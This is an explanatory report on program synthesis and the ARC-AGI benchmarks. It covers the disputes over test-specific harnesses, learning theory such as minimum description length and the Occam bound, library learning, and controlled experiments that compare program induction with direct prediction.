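A harness can contain knowledge about the test, in which case its score partly reflects what its writers knew. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a controlled study, explains that a harness for *ARC-AGI-3* can present each turn of a game as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects, or a list of what just changed. A model that receives a summary of the objects no longer has to find them, and finding them is part of what the games test.

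Symbolica's result set off an argument on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv relayed the makers' claim that their harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed readers to its prompts. A developer who had worked on early versions of Agentica answered that the framework is general, but any application needs its own controls and instructions for using them. On this view, Symbolica was testing how well a model plays with convenient controls but no solutions.

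The prompts are about ARC-AGI-3, but Agentica can still be general. The important question is how much this kind of preparation inflates the score, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways it could. A harness may fit particular games that its makers have seen. ARC Prize published an extreme example, a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on the public set. A harness may also fit the whole genre, with strategies that help in any game of this type and nowhere else.

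Symbolica's scores by game show little sign of fitting to particular games. Before the full release, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, so outsiders were most likely to know these in advance. A harness tuned to known games would normally do better on them, but Symbolica's agent averaged 34% on those three and 36% on the other 22. Three games are too few to settle the question, and the scores don't rule out fitting to the genre, which is what Chollet alleged.

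ARC Prize's own experiment shows that the performance of such harnesses carries over unreliably to unseen games, though the foundation concludes that it does not carry over. The foundation tested the hired researchers' harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87, a game that was not among the three the researchers had worked from, but stayed at 0.0% on BP35. Symbolica's agent had a similar pattern, scoring 69% on TR87 and 0.22% on BP35.

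Some of Symbolica's critics also objected that the public games were easier than the hidden ones, as the paper said. ARC Prize has since reversed that position, and its testing policy as of late November 2026 describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The policy expects a sound system to score up to 15 percentage points higher on the semi-private games, so a harness that scores 36% in public should score between 36% and 51% on them. A clearly lower score would support Chollet's criticism.

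Entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* suggest that knowledge of the genre helps a lot. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, to the games and gave it memory and the ability to run code. It scored 5.2% on the public set for $2,912. The foundation also built a harness with as much human intelligence in it as its makers could add, and that one scored 95.3%. The leaderboard does not show whether the two ran on the same model, so part of the gap may have another cause.

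Several later entries need less human help than Symbolica's and look more like program synthesis. In July 2026 Sergey Rodionov reported 99.0% on the public games for $400, using an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it and plans its moves inside it. Ryan Brown's agent, which reached 99.9% for $654, must show that any rule it proposes would reproduce everything it has recorded before it can make another move. OPINE-World, which reached 78.4%, uses an established technique called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One agent plays the game while another rewrites a program that imitates it and looks for cases where the imitation fails. The next version of the program must fit each of those cases.

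In all of these systems, an agent infers an explicit program from limited experience and uses it to choose its actions, a skill Ndea hopes to build into a learner from the ground up. The scores are self-reported, on games that anyone can study, and came months after Symbolica's, when better language models may have been available. Even so, they show that writing the rules as a program is a practical way to play unfamiliar games, at least for a system with a strong language model.

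It is also becoming harder to separate a model from its harness. A commercial model may already use tools that its maker runs out of sight, so a test of the "bare" model can include a hidden harness. ARC Prize now reports ARC-AGI-3 scores under two conditions, one with a minimal harness that is the same for every company and another that uses memory features from the model's own maker. It also expects the best general ideas from outside harnesses to become part of commercial models. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If the same happens to program-writing loops, Poetiq and Symbolica will lose much of their advantage even though they were right about the method.

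### Harnesses on open models

A venture can reduce its dependence on the large laboratories by using an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. The AI company Imbue (2026) put its evolutionary loop around one such model, Kimi K2.5. The loop generates many candidate solutions, keeps those that do best on the examples and has the model produce variations on them. It raised the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 12.1% to 34.0%, at $2.67 a puzzle.

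The relative gain is large, but the harness removed only a quarter of the model's failures. Opus 4.6 solved 79% of the same public puzzles without a harness, at $3.81 each. The weaker model with search cost about a dollar less per puzzle but solved far fewer. This gap challenges the view that ideas matter more than compute, although better training methods, as well as more compute, may separate the two models.

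In June 2026 Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python in a live session (ARC Prize, 2026). Entrants competed for a share of $37,500. The win shows that a program-writing harness can lead a contest without access to a frontier model, but the other entrants were under the same restrictions.

Two older entries bear more directly on Ndea's plan for a growing library. In September 2025 Eric Pang had a language model evolve a library of Python programs, reusing useful pieces from one puzzle in the next. That same month, Jeremy Berman evolved instructions in plain English. ARC Prize ran both systems on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Pang's scored 26.0% for $476 and Berman's 29.4% for $3,648. The library system's cost, roughly an eighth of the other's, is in line with what one would expect from Chollet's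 2025 plan, but the systems differ in other ways too, so this was not a controlled test of library learning.

### Probabilistic programs as a separate route

The Probabilistic Computation Project (ProbComp) tries to build the learner itself. Its work grew out of research at MIT, and its page, *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026), calls it "an alternative shot-on-goal for AGI". ProbComp's programs contain random choices, and running one generates made-up data. Given real data, an inference algorithm works backwards to find which choices, or which program, most likely produced them.

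The toy puzzle shows what this adds to ordinary program search. If a misprint changed the top left cell of the first output from 0 to 5, an exact search would reject every program, because none of the five primitives can produce a 5. A probabilistic version could assume that each cell has a 1% chance of being misprinted as one of the other nine digits. Each additional wrong cell would then make a program about 890 times less likely. "Mirror, then replace" gets one cell wrong and "mirror, then swap" gets two, so the first, which is the right rule, would still be about 890 times more likely.

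The method can still choose the wrong rule. If the misprint had changed the 2 to a 1 in the one cell that distinguishes replace from swap, "mirror, then swap" would have fitted all three pairs exactly, and the system would have chosen it with great confidence.

Tolerance for noise matters for the larger bet on program synthesis because Ndea's public account of symbolic descent leaves a gap in how to handle noisy data. Probabilistic programs are designed for such data and can quantify their uncertainty.

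Engineers write part of the code in ProbComp's systems, and the systems learn part from data and synthesize the rest from descriptions in ordinary language. To find good programs, they use methods such as sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of candidate explanations and, as data arrive, drops the unlikely ones and copies the likely ones. According to the project, existing deep-learning software does not support this mixture of methods, so ProbComp has had to build its own tools and has been designing its own chips. It therefore depends less on the large laboratories than any of the harness companies do, but it also benefits less from the money those laboratories put into hardware and software.

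The project claims that its tools need about a twentieth of the code that experts would write by hand, at similar or better speed, and that its specialised hardware could use between 100 and 10,000 times less power for this kind of work. It also claims to have beaten machine learning in several applications since 2019, but doesn't name them. Shorter code and lower power use would be valuable and are relevant to the question of compute, but they don't show progress towards general intelligence. To show that, the project would need a result on a broad set of unfamiliar tasks.

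### Laboratories with other new ideas

Many investors who agree with Chollet that AI needs new ideas are not betting on program synthesis. Recursive, whose founders include Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $650 million to build AI that improves AI. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* notes that it had published no concrete technical results. A system that rewrites its own code does search for programs in a broad sense, but Recursive is not proposing to explain data with short symbolic models. It raised 14 times as much as Poetiq, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD invested in it, so it is not a bet that compute won't matter. Flapping Airplanes, AMI Labs and NeoCognition are other young laboratories looking for new ideas outside program synthesis. If one of them succeeded, it would support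 the claim that AI needs new ideas but weaken the claim that program synthesis is the one it needs.

### The ventures side by side

| Venture | Method | Dependence on frontier models | Best independently checked result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq | A meta-system builds agents that write and repair programs | High; runs on commercial models such as Gemini and GPT | 54% on semi-private ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 |
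| Symbolica | A model works in an open Python session and can start more agents | High; runs on Claude and GPT | None; reports 85.28% on public ARC-AGI-2 and 36.08% on public ARC-AGI-3 | February and March 2026 |
| Confluence Labs | A model writes code over long sessions against an exact criterion | High; uses the latest language models | None; reports 97.9% on public ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 |
| Imbue | An evolutionary loop around a language model | Medium; works with open and commercial models | None; reports 34.0% on public ARC-AGI-2 with Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 |
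| Tufa Labs | A small open model plays by writing and running Python | Low | First place in the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone contest | June 2026 |
| ProbComp | Probabilistic inference over programs | Low; builds its own tools | None on a test of general intelligence | June 2026 |

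## Theory: why short programs should generalise and why they are hard to find

Poetiq, Symbolica and Confluence Labs get their candidate programs from a large language model, whereas Ndea wants a learner that finds short programs itself. The case for such a learner depends on three claims: the shortest rule that reproduces the examples is the most likely to hold for new inputs, the problems worth solving have short rules, and a computer can find those rules with a feasible amount of compute. Mathematicians have proved versions of the first claim, but nobody has proved the other two.

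### Short descriptions and prediction

A string of a million zeros takes a million characters to write, but a one-line loop can print it. The loop could continue past the millionth zero, so it predicts what comes next as well as describing the data. *A theory of incremental compression* (Franz, Antonenko and Soletskvi, 2019) uses this example to explain why short descriptions tend to generalise.

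The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the H in Chollet's formula for intelligence, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For most strings it is very close to the length of the string itself, according to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). Any language has far fewer short programs than there are long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A program far shorter than the data it reproduces is therefore unlikely to match it by chance, and has probably found a real regularity.

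Minimum description length, the principle behind Ndea's symbolic descent, turns this into a formula. The best model H of some data D is the one that minimises

```
L(H) + L(D | H)
```

where L(H) is the length of the model in bits and L(D | H) is the length of whatever someone who already has the model would still need in order to reconstruct the data. In the toy puzzle, writing out the twelve cells of the example outputs takes about 40 bits, at ten possible digits per cell. "Mirror, then replace" takes under 5 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. If a misprint turned one cell into a 5, the program would need a correction giving the cell and the digit. Program and correction together take about 11 bits, so the principle keeps the rule and treats the misprint as an exception.

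Ray Solomonoff had a more ambitious idea in the 1960s. He combined the predictions of every program that fits the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out his formulas, which in words are:

```
M(x) = sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x
probability that the next bit is b, given x = M(xb) / M(x)
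```

M(x) is the chance that a computer prints something beginning with x if coin flips choose its program. A program that is ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. When replace and swap tie after two pairs of the toy puzzle, Solomonoff's method would give each answer a probability of about one half rather than having to pick one.

No computer can calculate M exactly, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify all of them. Researchers can approximate M more and more closely, but *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on what neural networks learn, notes that even the approximations are exponentially slow.

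### What fitting the examples proves

A simpler result, the Occam bound, gives a guarantee that anyone can work out by hand. Schapire and Sinha (2019), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, prove it in a few lines. Call a program bad if it gives wrong answers on at least a fraction ε of inputs. A bad program passes one randomly drawn example with probability at most 1 − ε, and passes m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are 2^L programs of L bits, so the chance that any bad one passes every example is at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, any L-bit program that fits all m examples satisfies

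```
error <= (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m
```

A six-step program in a language of 100 primitives takes about 40 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its error looks like this, next to the bound for a program of 10 bits:

| Examples | 40-bit program | 10-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 100 | 31% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 1.0% |

At three examples the formula gives a maximum error of 1,024% for the longer program, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. Making programs shorter doesn't solve this. Even if someone named a single program before seeing any data and it passed three random examples, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it errs on no more than about 63% of inputs.

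The bound depends on L because a search that tries many programs will find some that fit by luck. Schapire demonstrated this in class by asking each student to write down 20 bits, which he compared with the results of 20 coin flips. In a class of 95, the best match had two errors in the first ten bits but four in the other ten. About five students in a class that size should match at least eight of ten bits by chance.

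A guided search can also find a program that fits the examples by luck, even though it tests fewer programs. If the guide uses the examples to shortlist a million programs out of a trillion, L in the bound is still 40 bits, because the shortlist depends on the data. The lecture notes include a faulty proof with a similar mistake. A designer who adds a primitive to a language because a public puzzle needs it also loses the guarantee for that puzzle.

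Learning from three examples must therefore depend on something the bound leaves out. One candidate is the amount of information in each output. The proof counts only whether a program passes or fails each example, but a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours can take 10^100 different values. If wrong programs produced random grids, one example would almost certainly eliminate every wrong program among the 10^12 with six steps. But real wrong programs often share steps with the right one and agree with it on many inputs. In the toy puzzle, the three outputs nominally contain 40 bits, but they only cut the 25 two-step programs to two, which is 3.6 bits of evidence. In a richer language, there would be more programs for the same grids to rule out.

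A puzzle's designer also helps by picking pairs that expose the rule, as the third toy pair does by including a 2, whereas the bound assumes random examples. But the designer may also choose a test grid unlike any of the examples, and then the bound wouldn't apply even with thousands of pairs.

How well a program generalises and how hard it is to find both depend largely on the prior, meaning the language and the probabilities that the learner gives to programs before it sees the data. In the general form of the bound, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) applies to neural networks, the prior probability P of a program takes the place of its length. A system that tries programs from the most probable to the least will also reach the right one within 1/P attempts, because at most 1/P programs can have a probability of P or more. The right rule is quicker to find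 and easier to trust if it is short in the chosen language, but no theorem guarantees that it will be.

People also seem to expect simple rules, and this can mislead them. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) edited hand-written reference solutions line by line to find programs that reproduce people's answers. Programs that reproduced wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the reference solutions, while those that reproduced correct answers were 5.2% shorter. The editing procedure favours shorter programs, so the gap between the two figures matters more than either alone. A program search would reject any of these wrong rules that failed an example, so the finding is a warning only for puzzles where a wrong, shorter rule fits every example pair.

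### The price of each extra step

With 100 primitives there are 10^12 six-step programs. A computer that checks a million programs a second needs about 11.6 days to try them all. If a neural network narrows the choice to ten primitives at each step, only a million programs remain, and the search takes a second.

Guidance of this kind can discard the answer. If the network leaves out the right primitive 5% of the time at each step, it keeps all six right ones in only about 74% of tasks (0.95^6). If keeping 30 primitives cut the misses to 1% a step, the search could succeed on 94% of tasks but would take up to 12 minutes. The system could instead fall back on the full list when the shortlist fails, but then about a quarter of the tasks would again take days.

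Longer programs make both problems worse. At twelve steps, the blind search would take about 32 billion years. The guided search would take 11.6 days and succeed on 54% of tasks at the 5% miss rate. Guidance doubles the length of program the system can reach in a given time, but the time still grows exponentially with length.

Designers keep the language small for the same reason. *DeepCoder* (2017), which describes a system that uses a neural network to predict which functions a program will need, explains that a general-purpose language such as C++ makes the search space far too big.

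Game-playing systems show that strong guidance is possible. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun describes how a network scores the possible moves in chess or Go so that the system explores only the best ones. He says the basic idea dates from the 1960s and the training methods made the difference. A system learns whether its moves were good only after the game ends, and must then work out which of them contributed to the result. Program search has the same difficulty, and its guide must also handle a new rule in each puzzle, whereas the rules of Go never change.

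### When a library pays for itself

Each piece stored in the library, or helper, shortens some programs but adds an option at every step, as in the toy puzzle. If a language has n primitives and k helpers shorten a program from s steps to r, the library speeds up the search only when (n + k)^r is smaller than n^s.

For the six-step program in a language of 100 primitives, a library that saves one step shortens the search only if it has no more than about 150 helpers. A library that halves the program to three steps can have up to 9,900. If the system adds 100 helpers and the solution uses none of them, the blind search grows 64-fold, from 11.6 days to about two years. *AbstractBeam* (2024) found the same trade-off in a working system: helpers made the search wider and shallower, and unused ones could cancel the benefit. Changing the language also meant regenerating the data used to train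 the guide.

The standard way to choose helpers is by how much they compress the programs found so far. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, write the value of a set of helpers as

```
utility = sum over helpers of (size of helper x number of solved programs that use it)
```

with a rule against counting a helper twice when it sits inside another. A two-step helper that appears in 30 programs is worth 60, more than a five-step helper that appears in ten. They prove that finding even the single best helper is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. In practice, good shortcuts exist. The algorithm in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) builds helpers piece by piece and drops any partial one whose best possible value is below that of a helper it already has.

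A harder problem is that compression favours abstractions that were useful in the past. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) gives the example of a helper function that draws polygons. A version that also takes side length as an input is more general, but it may compress the solved tasks less, so the system may reject it.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested how people choose what to save for reuse. Sixty participants built ten-by-ten black-and-white patterns from simple shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate pattern. In one experiment, each target extended an earlier one. In the other, groups of four targets shared a hidden part, so the best pattern to save was one that would help with later targets. A model that compresses expected future tasks fitted people's choices better than compression of past tasks or a language model's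 typical choices did. The study is small and its setting artificial, and its definition of the ideal choice leaves open how a learner should predict future tasks. Ndea's library would need a way to do this, since it is meant for problems that nobody has listed in advance.

### Length depends on the language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the toy language had no replace primitive and needed two operations to do the same job. "Mirror, then swap" would then be the shortest program that fits the first two pairs, and a learner that preferred short programs would choose the wrong rule. *Parsimonious Inference* (2021) makes the general point that the choice of interpreter, the program that runs the code, reflects the chooser's subjective prior beliefs.

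The classic reply is that the choice of language hardly matters in the long run. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other through a translator, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length, however long the data are. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible for a billion bits of data, but it is about a hundred times longer than a 40-bit solution to a puzzle.

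A better reply for program synthesis is that the learner can spread the bits needed to define a language over many tasks. A primitive that takes 100 bits to define adds only a tenth of a bit per task if the system uses it for 1,000 tasks. But given the objection, brevity still doesn't guarantee good generalisation. Short programs generalise if the language suits the problems, and that fit has to come from human designers or from experience.

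### Neural networks that find rules of their own

Explicit program search may be unnecessary if trained networks already learn short rules. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that many models find highly compressible solutions on real data. This compressibility gives useful bounds on the models' error even when they have many more weights than training examples.

Researchers have also found algorithms inside neural networks. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Trained on about 30% of the pairs, it at first memorised them and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it suddenly got the others right. By then it was placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles, a method that works for every pair. The essay argues that deep learning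 may be a tractable form of program synthesis, but acknowledges that such cases don't show that networks always learn this way.

Language models seem to have a more general mechanism. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Yang and colleagues, who found that some components turn words into abstract variables and others detect patterns among those variables. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to see when such mechanisms appear. The networks were given one example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a second sequence with the same pattern but different tokens. To test whether a network was using abstract roles, Li and Webb altered its internal state as if A had been B and counted how often its answer switched to match the other pattern.

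With 200 training examples, the answer almost never switched, and the networks also failed on new sequences. With 100,000 examples, it always switched. More varied training data also made switching more common. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer switched 5% of the time when there were two rules and 95% of the time when there were ten. Simpler networks without the attention mechanism of modern language models developed the same signs of symbolic processing, so the data mattered more than the network's design.

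*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) looked for structure in seven existing language models. Replacing a network's internal representations with a formula that pairs each item with its position, such as "clever" with "adjective of the object", left its behaviour almost unchanged. When McCoy and colleagues edited a single pair in OpenAI's GPT-OSS to move "clever" from the object to the subject, the model responded as if the sentence had been about a clever subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as predicted 90.3% of the time.

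These findings weaken the claim that general intelligence requires a separate search over discrete programs, but they show where such a search might still help. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure as approximate and cite many studies in which networks handle new combinations of familiar parts badly. A network may develop orderly representations only for the combinations it was trained on, whereas an explicit program applies each operation exactly, whatever it is combined with.

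Li and Webb's networks needed varied data to train, but once they had enough, they inferred the rule for each new sequence from a single example. Their need for data therefore doesn't by itself show that program synthesis has an advantage, even though Ndea wants to learn from a handful of examples. The networks used the data to acquire general machinery, much as Chollet's 2025 plan would extract a library from very large datasets before solving anything. Both approaches need data to build their prior, and it is an open question which needs less.

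Gradient descent can learn a small library of operations, though it doesn't always use them efficiently. The system in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* was trained to shift sequences by one to five places. It learned one symbol for a single shift and another for a double shift, and combined them to shift by eight places, which was not in its training data. Its program was correct but took six steps, four single shifts and two double ones, when four double shifts would have been enough.

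### Problems without a short program

The rules of chess are short, but the rules for recognising a face may not be. A search for a 200-bit program already has about 10^60 candidates, and a program that recognises faces could need millions of bits. Gradient descent, by contrast, routinely sets millions of weights.

Common sense may be similar. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge as logical rules, now holds more than 25 million of them. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling says such rules lose accuracy in subjects with many exceptions. For example, not all people love their children.

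LeCun adds that nobody can predict everything in the physical world, because sensors miss most of it and what they record is noisy. Short laws exist only after someone has chosen what to ignore. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume and temperature and leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. The planets' apparent backward motion looked complicated until astronomers treated the Earth as one planet among others. He thinks the representation is the crucial part, and he wants neural networks to learn it.

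Defenders of short programs can answer part of this with the minimum description length principle. Noise is incompressible under every model, so it adds the same length to every description, and the principle still favours the simplest account of the rest. But someone still has to find the representation in which a short law holds. That work is easy to overlook in the toy puzzle, where the data already come as a neat grid of digits.

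The natural compromise is to divide the work between a neural network and a symbolic program. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who worked with Kaelbling, used a network to recognise objects in a picture and a program to answer questions about how they relate. She told Scientific American that a purely neural system needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needed a tenth as many and still reached 92% with a hundredth. Her programs were short because the network had already turned pixels into objects, so the result supports the neural half of Ndea's original plan at least as much as the symbolic half.

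### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of AI that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. General methods also won in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks building in knowledge helps at first and later holds a system back.

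Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more compute. Supporters of large neural networks often cite it, but guided program synthesis uses both methods. Sutton warns against hand-coding the contents of minds, and his examples include "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". That warning applies directly to Chollet's 2019 sketch of a solver, which relied on a domain-specific language built from notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. It applies much less to a system that learns its own library.

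Sutton is unconvinced by hybrids. He told the journalist who wrote the Scientific American article that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Critics reply that Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves, and that AlphaGo used networks to prune its search. Both programs combine search and learning well, but people gave them the exact rules of the game. A general system would have to discover the rules for itself, and program synthesis still needs a lot of compute to do that.

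Sutton's lesson is awkward for a small company even if program synthesis is the kind of method he favours. He observes that human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system when compute is fixed, but that compute doesn't stay fixed for long. In the search with 100 primitives, a thousand times more hardware lets a blind search reach programs one and a half steps longer in the same time. With a guide that keeps ten options at each step, the gain is three steps. Better guidance therefore makes each additional chip more useful, including to any larger rival that learns how Ndea's guide works.

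## Controlled experiments on learned program synthesis

Theory explains why better guidance lets a search go further, but experiments are needed to find out how good the guidance gets in practice and whether a neural network that predicts answers directly would do as well. Researchers give both kinds of system the same problems and, in the best studies, the same training data. Most of the domains are small and artificial, but the experiments change one thing at a time, which benchmark contests rarely do.

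### Two methods that solve different puzzles

DeepCoder (2017) uses a network's predictions to guide a search over programs, but people still had to write the operations it chooses from. In 2021, Kevin Ellis and colleagues reduced the need for hand-written operations with DreamCoder, which starts from a small language and extends it. DreamCoder solves tasks by guided search, stores pieces that recur in the solutions as new primitives, and retrains the network that guides its search on both the solved tasks and programs it generates from its library. Chollet's 2025 plan for Ndea follows much the same cycle. But Macfarlane and Bonnet judge in *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024) that machines have made limited progress at designing their own languages, and many later systems have a large language model write Python instead.

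*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares writing a program with predicting the answer. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion weights, on the same practice puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program for each puzzle (induction), and the other learned to write the answer grid itself (transduction). To make the puzzles, Li and colleagues wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each of which solves one ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle and generates new inputs for it. OpenAI's models then varied and recombined these programs to make 100,000 new puzzles.

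On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, with two tries each, induction solved 18.78% and transduction 15.25%. A combined system, which runs a program if one fits the examples and otherwise uses transduction's direct answer, solved 26.50%. These scores imply that both methods solved at most about 7.5% of the puzzles, so each missed most of what the other solved. The difference was not due to chance, because each method still did better on the same puzzles when Li and colleagues trained more copies from different random starting points. Programs did better at counting, and direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

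Li and colleagues had reason to be surprised, because RobustFill, a 2017 study of text transformations, had found induction superior. Another reason was that, in theory, two networks with the same design should converge on the same answers if they have unlimited training data.

When there are only a few examples, the Occam bound does not rule out a program that fits all of them but fails on a new input. In their experiment, about 9% of the programs that reproduced every example gave the wrong output for the new grid. In about half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the programs that fit the examples were right, so a majority vote would have fixed the mistake.

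The comparison has two weaknesses. Induction generated 2,048 programs per puzzle, while transduction kept only its 20 most likely grids, so the methods used different amounts of compute at test time. Li and colleagues also supplied a lot of knowledge through the 100 programs and a Python library for tasks such as detecting symmetry and extracting objects. Unlike a DSL, the library doesn't limit what a program can do, but it does point the model to the ideas that matter in these puzzles.

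A larger version of the combined system reached 56.75%, close to the 60.2% of an average person. Akyürek and colleagues raised this to 61.9% by improving the direct-prediction part, but scored 47.1% without Li's models. By December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reported that every leading entry combined the two methods, while the best entry using only one scored around 40%. The later refinement loops of Poetiq and Symbolica write programs with much larger models, which can also answer directly, so their scores don't show how much each method contributes.

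This is mixed evidence for Ndea's first claim, that general intelligence requires program synthesis, because program synthesis and direct prediction each added something the other lacked.

### Searching inside a neural network

Macfarlane and Bonnet looked for a middle way in which a neural network represents programs and gradient descent searches among them. In their latent program network, an encoder turns each example pair into a point in a 256-dimensional space, and the average of these points is the first guess at the rule. A decoder takes the average and an input grid and produces the output grid. If the decoder gets the examples wrong, the system adjusts the point by gradient descent, keeping the weights fixed, and tries again. The system never writes any code.

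In one experiment, a network had to paste a four-by-four pattern wherever a blue cell appeared in a ten-by-ten grid. When the patterns were unlike those in training, its first guess was never right, but after 100 steps of search it got 88% right.

They compared it with two ways of adapting an ordinary network. In-context learning, in which the network reads the examples and the new input together and answers in one pass without changing its weights, scored 0%. Test-time training, which adjusts the weights on the task's own examples before answering, never scored above 2%.

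The latent program network, however, encodes the whole program as one point in latent space and runs the decoder once, so it has no natural way to carry out a rule that takes more steps than the rules it trained on.

### The Neural Language Interpreter

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, published in April 2026, addresses this weakness with a system called the Neural Language Interpreter. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues replaced the single point with a sequence of tokens, each standing for an operation the system must invent.

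Bonnet works at Ndea, so this paper is the closest thing to a technical result from the company's staff. But Macfarlane did his share of the work as a visiting student at the University of Alberta, and Google and the cloud company Modal donated compute. The paper thanks Chollet for early conversations about programs that can repeat steps and handle longer problems, but does not link the system to symbolic descent.

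The interpreter has a vocabulary of 512 tokens, which mean nothing at the start of training. It learns their meaning as follows:

1. The training procedure hides one pair from a task and shows the system the others.
2. An encoder reads these pairs and proposes a program, a sequence of up to four or ten tokens depending on the experiment. One special token means "do nothing", so the system can also write shorter programs.
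3. The executor, a small neural network, takes the hidden pair's input and the first token and produces an intermediate result. It then takes that result and the second token, and so on to the end.
4. The training procedure compares the final result with the hidden output and adjusts the weights of both networks. It also adds a small penalty for using many different tokens.

The executor uses the same weights at every step, so a longer program only requires running it more times. The penalty encourages the system to build new rules from operations it already has instead of giving each rule its own token.

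Gradient descent can't normally train such a system because choosing a token is all or nothing, like choosing between mirror and flip in the toy puzzle. The interpreter gets round this with the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which replaces the choice with a mixture:

```
mixture = softmax((scores + random noise) / temperature)
```

Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose mirror scores 2 and flip scores 1. Without the noise, a temperature of 8 gives a mixture of 53% mirror and 47% flip, so a small change in the scores shifts the result smoothly. A temperature of 0.5 gives 88% mirror and 12% flip, which is much closer to choosing only one. Training starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. The noise makes the shares vary from run to run, as they would if the system were drawing tokens at random.

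Cooling too fast made training fail. With 1,000 steps of cooling, the system scored 0% even on tasks like those it had trained on, compared with 100% when cooling took 10,000 steps.

The same trick allows a search at test time, starting from the program the encoder proposes. The system makes 1,024 noisy copies of that program, or 8,192 in the hardest of the three tests below, and adjusts each copy with 100 steps of gradient descent to better reproduce the task's examples. The search changes only the mixtures of tokens, not the weights.

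Macfarlane and colleagues designed three tests on sequences of 20 symbols. In Shift-L, the system trained on shifts of one to five places and then had to shift by six to ten. In Shift-P, it trained on shifts of seven to nine places and had to work out shifts of one to three. In Comp-I, it trained on more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a sequence, and had to combine two or more of them.

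| Method | Shift-L | Shift-P | Comp-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Latent program network with gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Interpreter, first guess only | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Interpreter, random search around the encoder's guess | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| Interpreter, gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

Test-time training did no better than in-context learning. Every method scored at least 95% on tasks like those in training, so they differ mainly in how they handle new lengths and combinations.

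Macfarlane and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The full version averaged 97% on the new tasks. Removing the repeated use of one executor, or making either the program or the intermediate results continuous instead of discrete, cut this to between 1% and 5%. Without the "do nothing" token, the system scored 24%. This is good evidence that discrete steps and repetition produce the generalisation, at least in tasks of this kind.

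The training comparison was fair to the baselines. Their networks were four times as wide as the interpreter's, and Macfarlane and colleagues also trained deeper versions to match the compute needed to run the interpreter. The deeper versions did worse on familiar tasks and no better on new ones. It is less clear whether the test-time comparison was fair, because the paper's settings tables list a search budget only for the interpreter.

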